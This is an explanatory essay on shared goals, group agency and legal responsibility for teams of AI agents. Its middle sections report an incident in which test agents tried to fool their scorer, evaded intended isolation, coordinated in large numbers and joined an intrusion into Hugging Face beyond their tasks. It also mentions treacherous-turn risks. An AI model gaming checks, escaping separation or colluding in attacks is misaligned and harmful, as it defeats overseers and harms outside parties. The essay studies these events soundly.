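Suppose fixing the shop's payment code becomes too big a job for one conversation, so the assistant divides it among three agents. One reads the logs, one writes code and one tests it. Each is a separate virtual instance with its own instructions and cache, and they may run on chips in different cities. Together they stop the double charges. Each agent may have had that goal, the team as a whole may have had it, or each agent may have just done its own narrower job.

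### Shared goals, aggregate effects and group agents

Agents have a shared goal if each of them aims at the same outcome. An aggregate effect is an outcome that agents produce together without any of them aiming at it. For example, if thousands of shops' assistants check payment records before resending, they may slow down the payment company's servers. No assistant aims at the slowdown, so if the company adds servers, none will send extra requests to restore it. A group agent is a collective with goals of its own, which may differ from its members' goals.

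Two agents can seem to share a goal when they don't. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that many goals are indexical, meaning that they count as achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Two agents that each want to pass their own test want different outcomes, and would be rivals if only one could pass. But two agents that both want the shop's customers charged once would each be satisfied if the other did it.

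The best-known account of group agents comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says that an agent has states that represent how things are, has other states that represent how it would like things to be, and can act on both. He thinks companies, courts and states can meet these conditions, but the pedestrians on a street don't, because treating them as one agent explains nothing. Workers on strike share an intention and act together, but List counts them as many agents.

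List extends the account to AI by treating group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people and their organisation as the hardware. Block imagined such a system, a nation of people with radios, but List's examples are ordinary institutions. A team of AI agents combines the cases of AI and group agents, since its members run on chips and are organised through messages and rules.

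List also notes that what a company believes and wants depends on its members' attitudes and how they are organised, while developers' attitudes only help to cause what an AI system does. So a team of AI agents could have a goal that none of their developers has, just as an adult can have goals that neither parent has.

### The discursive dilemma

A group's attitudes can differ from those of most of its members even if it decides everything by majority vote. Suppose the three agents have to decide whether to block the shop's resend step. They agree that they should block it if, and only if, timed-out payments have usually gone through and the payment company charges for repeats. Having read different records, they disagree about the facts:

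| | Timed-out payments usually went through | The company charges for repeats | Block the resend step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. If the team votes only on the conclusion, it does not block the resend step, and its decision conflicts with the premises the majority accepts. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it blocks the step, although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

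Now suppose agent 2 also rejects the first premise, so that it answers no to everything. The agents' opinions about blocking are still yes, no and no, but only one agent now accepts the first premise, so a team that votes on premises does not block the resend step. No rule based only on the agents' opinions about blocking could predict both decisions. The team's attitude still supervenes on all its members' attitudes taken together. List and Pettit proved more general results of this kind.

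A group can accept a conclusion that all its members reject. If a team of three agents had to agree by majority vote that three conditions were met before blocking a step, and each agent doubted a different condition, the team would accept each condition by two votes to one. It would then block the step, even though every agent would think this was a mistake.

These examples concern judgements, and a single vote isn't enough to give the team a goal. To have the goal of blocking the resend step, the team would have to keep trying to block it, for instance by finding another way when the relevant file is locked. If agents 2 and 3 went along with this because of the vote, it would be hard to predict what the team did next from their own opinions. Copies of one model that have read the same evidence will usually agree, so the dilemma matters most for teams whose members have different information.

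### Whether group goals are shorthand

A sceptic can say that group goals are only shorthand. On this view, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" means that its managers, board members or shareholders intend this. List replies with an argument from explanation:

1. We can't make sense of what certain organised groups do without treating them as agents.
2. If we need to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has that property.
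3. So we have a provisional reason to believe that these groups are agents.

To support the first premise, he points out that economists model firms as rational agents and political scientists model the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union.

The discursive dilemma refutes the simplest version of the shorthand view, because the agents' opinions about blocking don't alone determine what the team does. A more careful sceptic could include the voting rule and the agents' opinions about the premises. For three agents that means nine votes and one rule, which are easy to follow, so we don't need to ascribe an attitude to the team. Nobody could follow the equivalent votes and rules for a company with 50,000 employees.

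Whether a group agent is indispensable therefore seems to depend on how much an observer can keep track of. Interpretationists can accept this, but it is awkward for List, who regards successful interpretation as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. Such an account might explain much teamwork without an additional group agent.

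### Two mice that watch each other

Rajcic and Søgaard show why it is hard to settle the matter by measuring the group's goal-directedness. They add a second mouse to the grid with the cheese. Neither mouse knows where it is, but each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they decide at the same time.

The measure of goal-directedness discussed earlier needs a diagram of causes without loops. If mouse A's choice $a$ affects mouse B's choice $b$ but not the reverse, the probability of a pair of choices is $P(a)\,P(b \mid a)$. If each choice depends on the other, one might try

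$$P(a \mid b)\,P(b \mid a),$$

but this needn't give probabilities at all. If each mouse always copies the other, the formula gives 1 for both going left and 1 for both going right, which adds up to 2. If A copies B while B does the opposite of A, every pair gets 0.

The goals themselves can also be hard to infer. If the mice are competing and B sees A walk away from the cheese, A may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To interpret the move, B has to consider what A expects B to think. Game theorists can analyse such cases, for example by splitting the problem into smaller games and looking for an equilibrium in each, where neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. But the work grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard add that these methods require the researcher to assume whether the agents are cooperating or competing, which is often what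 someone investigating a group wants to find out.

Agents that exchange messages usually take turns, so a researcher can remove the loop in which they affect each other by treating each message as a separate event. Agent A's first message affects agent B's reply, which affects A's second message. The problem is still large, because 1,200 agents with two options each have $2^{1200}$ possible combinations of choices, or about $10^{361}$.

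A high score for a group might not mean that the group is an agent. Suppose two mice have never met, and each always goes to the cheese. If a researcher scores them as one system with the goal of getting as many mice as possible to the cheese, the system gets $\log 4 = 1.39$, exactly twice the 0.69 that each mouse gets alone. The high score comes entirely from the mice's two separate goals. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest studying groups in simulations instead, changing the conditions to see which patterns of behaviour persist.

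### The motive behind an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of computer-security skills. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

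Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended, and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI didn't use such a check. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR concludes that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by this interest in the scorer, and less by a wish to steal answers.

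The figures behind this conclusion come from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. METR had AI agents read the transcripts, which included the reasoning that each agent wrote out as it worked, and label every motive they found. These were some of the labels:

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' work | 89 |
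| Getting resources that the agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Taking an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

When the AI had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both motives, because 97 and 89 add up to 186. So there is good evidence that nearly all of these agents were interested in the scorer, but much weaker evidence that this was their main motive. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might look at other agents' records to learn about the scorer.

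These figures may not hold for all 700 agents, because agents that joined during one busy hour may differ from those that started the attack. Also, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, assigned the labels, and METR didn't have time to check them closely. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model was deliberately misleading.

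An agent's written reasoning may also misrepresent why it acts, though these agents seem to have made little effort to disguise theirs. Many wanted to alter the records of their actions to fool the scorer, but METR saw no sign that they wanted to alter their written reasoning too.

### Individuals or the collective

Each label describes one agent, so the 60% figure applies to individual agents. METR also mentions a common objective and what the "collective" achieved, but it doesn't measure any motive of the group as a whole.

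A shared goal explains much of what happened. Each agent's goal was to pass its own test, but a single discovery about the scorer could have helped all of them. The agents had this goal before they formed a group, since they were usually already looking for a way to cheat when they came across the others. Their similar goals are unsurprising because most of them ran on the same weights and faced similar tests.

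The goal of breaking into Hugging Face, by contrast, began with a few agents and spread through messages. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active in the group soon joined the attack. One of them recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The spread of this goal doesn't by itself make it a goal of the group, since a fashion can also spread from person to person without being a group's goal.

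The way the agents organised their work is better evidence for a group agent. One coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, either directly or through others. An agent with little time left passed its notes to a successor. Another asked the group for permission to email an outsider, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it. But the agents were often poorly organised. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan and then went ahead.

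Some agents risked failing their own tests so that others could learn something, though many of them thought they had already lost their chance of passing. They may have been putting a group's goal ahead of their own, but an agent with the individual goal of helping its peers would do the same. Another agent set up an experiment that could have helped the others, then cancelled it because the risk to its own test was too great. An observer still had to know what each agent stood to lose to predict what it would do.

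One way to test whether a group of agents is itself an agent, with a goal of its own, would be to remove its most active members and see whether others take over their roles and continue. Something like this happened early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all eleven that METR's analysis had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, which suggests that it depended on those agents. But a new coordinator was active by the next day, and the remaining agents had little time to reorganise before Hugging Face shut them out that day.

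Researchers could also change what the members believe, as Højmark and colleagues did with single models. Suppose most of the agents learned that information about the scorer would no longer help anyone, while the assignments and voting rules stayed the same. If the agents then gradually stopped seeking that information, the group's pursuit of it probably depended on their separate goals. If the group kept assigning the work and finding new ways to do it, even though most members now thought it pointless, there would be a strong case that the group had the goal.

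The existing evidence fits agents pursuing a shared goal better than it fits a group agent. Investigators can also often explain what a group of AI agents did without attributing a goal to the group, because they can read each agent's messages and reasoning. Nobody can do that for the employees of a large company. But in this case there were so many transcripts that METR had to rely on AI to read most of them.

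### Who answers for what a group does

When a group causes harm, the blame its members deserve may add up to less than a single person would deserve for doing the same thing. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, calls this a responsibility gap and gives an example from Pettit. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but no individual was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List argues that some organised groups can themselves be responsible, in a way that doesn't reduce to the responsibility of their members.

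For AI systems that make high-stakes decisions on their own, List suggests that regulators should require either that engineers build the system to act as a moral agent or that somebody has agreed to take on liability for what it does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous. It adds that liability agreements can fill the gap in responsibility only if a separate reason to hold the group responsible already exists.

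OpenAI launched all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a court could consider whether it took enough care without deciding whether the agents formed a group agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which an AI system offers to speed up a family's internet connection, creates 17 copies of itself and brings in models from several other companies. Months later, the FBI reports that the family's network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which agent decided to use the connection or on whose behalf.

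Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need to establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's action to a human who may be liable for it. "Thick" identity groups AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can influence the systems themselves. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as one gets what she wants, punishing only one won't work either. The authorities have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

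Their argument doesn't require AI systems to be conscious or have any particular internal states. They treat goals behaviourally because a penalty works if it changes what a system does. Even bacteria have goals in this sense, since they swim towards food and away from poison. If a fine would make it harder for an AI system to achieve its goal, and the system can recognise this, it has a reason to avoid the fine whatever is happening inside it. This view is close to the working definition of a goal, which also depends on how a system adjusts when circumstances change.

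Arbel and colleagues propose a legal structure that would encourage clear boundaries to form between AI agents, rather than trying to discover where one agent ends and another begins. People would own an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, but AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a secure digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as approving purchases of up to $100. The law would treat anything done with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act.

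Since AI systems need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, a manager would have reason to give control only to agents that share its goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would tend to lose their resources and close. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with coherent goals. In List's terms, the law would create the conditions for group agents to form.

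### Objections to the proposal

Some legal scholars think the law should deal only with people. Jack Balkin argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots and AI systems cause harm. Arbel and colleagues answer with the example of a shop employee who goes on a killing spree. Punishing only the employer would be perverse, because the employer often couldn't have known what the employee was planning. The comparison is weaker for AI systems, since a developer can inspect, retrain or withdraw a model, and no employer has that kind of control over a worker. But an owner who must approve every step loses most of the benefit of using an agent.

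Another objection is that A-corps would protect the people behind harmful systems. Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be most useful to criminals. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which an owner would normally lose no more than the value of the A-corp. They point out that courts can already make owners pay sometimes, such as when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud. They are open to stricter rules if the existing ones prove insufficient.

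The incentives may also fail to influence the agents that cause harm. The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran for days at most and cared about a test score. A fine months later would not deter such an agent unless a longer-lived manager controlled it. Even if selection among A-corps works as expected, it doesn't help the victims of those that fail along the way. Registration also wouldn't prevent agents from different A-corps from forming an unofficial group, much as the OpenAI agents formed one that their developer never intended.

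Arbel and colleagues also consider the danger of a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop, and the danger that AI-run businesses gradually take power away from people. Both dangers are directly relevant to their central mechanism, which favours A-corps that acquire resources and guard them well. A fine that would ruin a small A-corp might be a minor expense for a very rich one, and a manager that obeyed the law only to protect its assets would then have much less reason to obey it.
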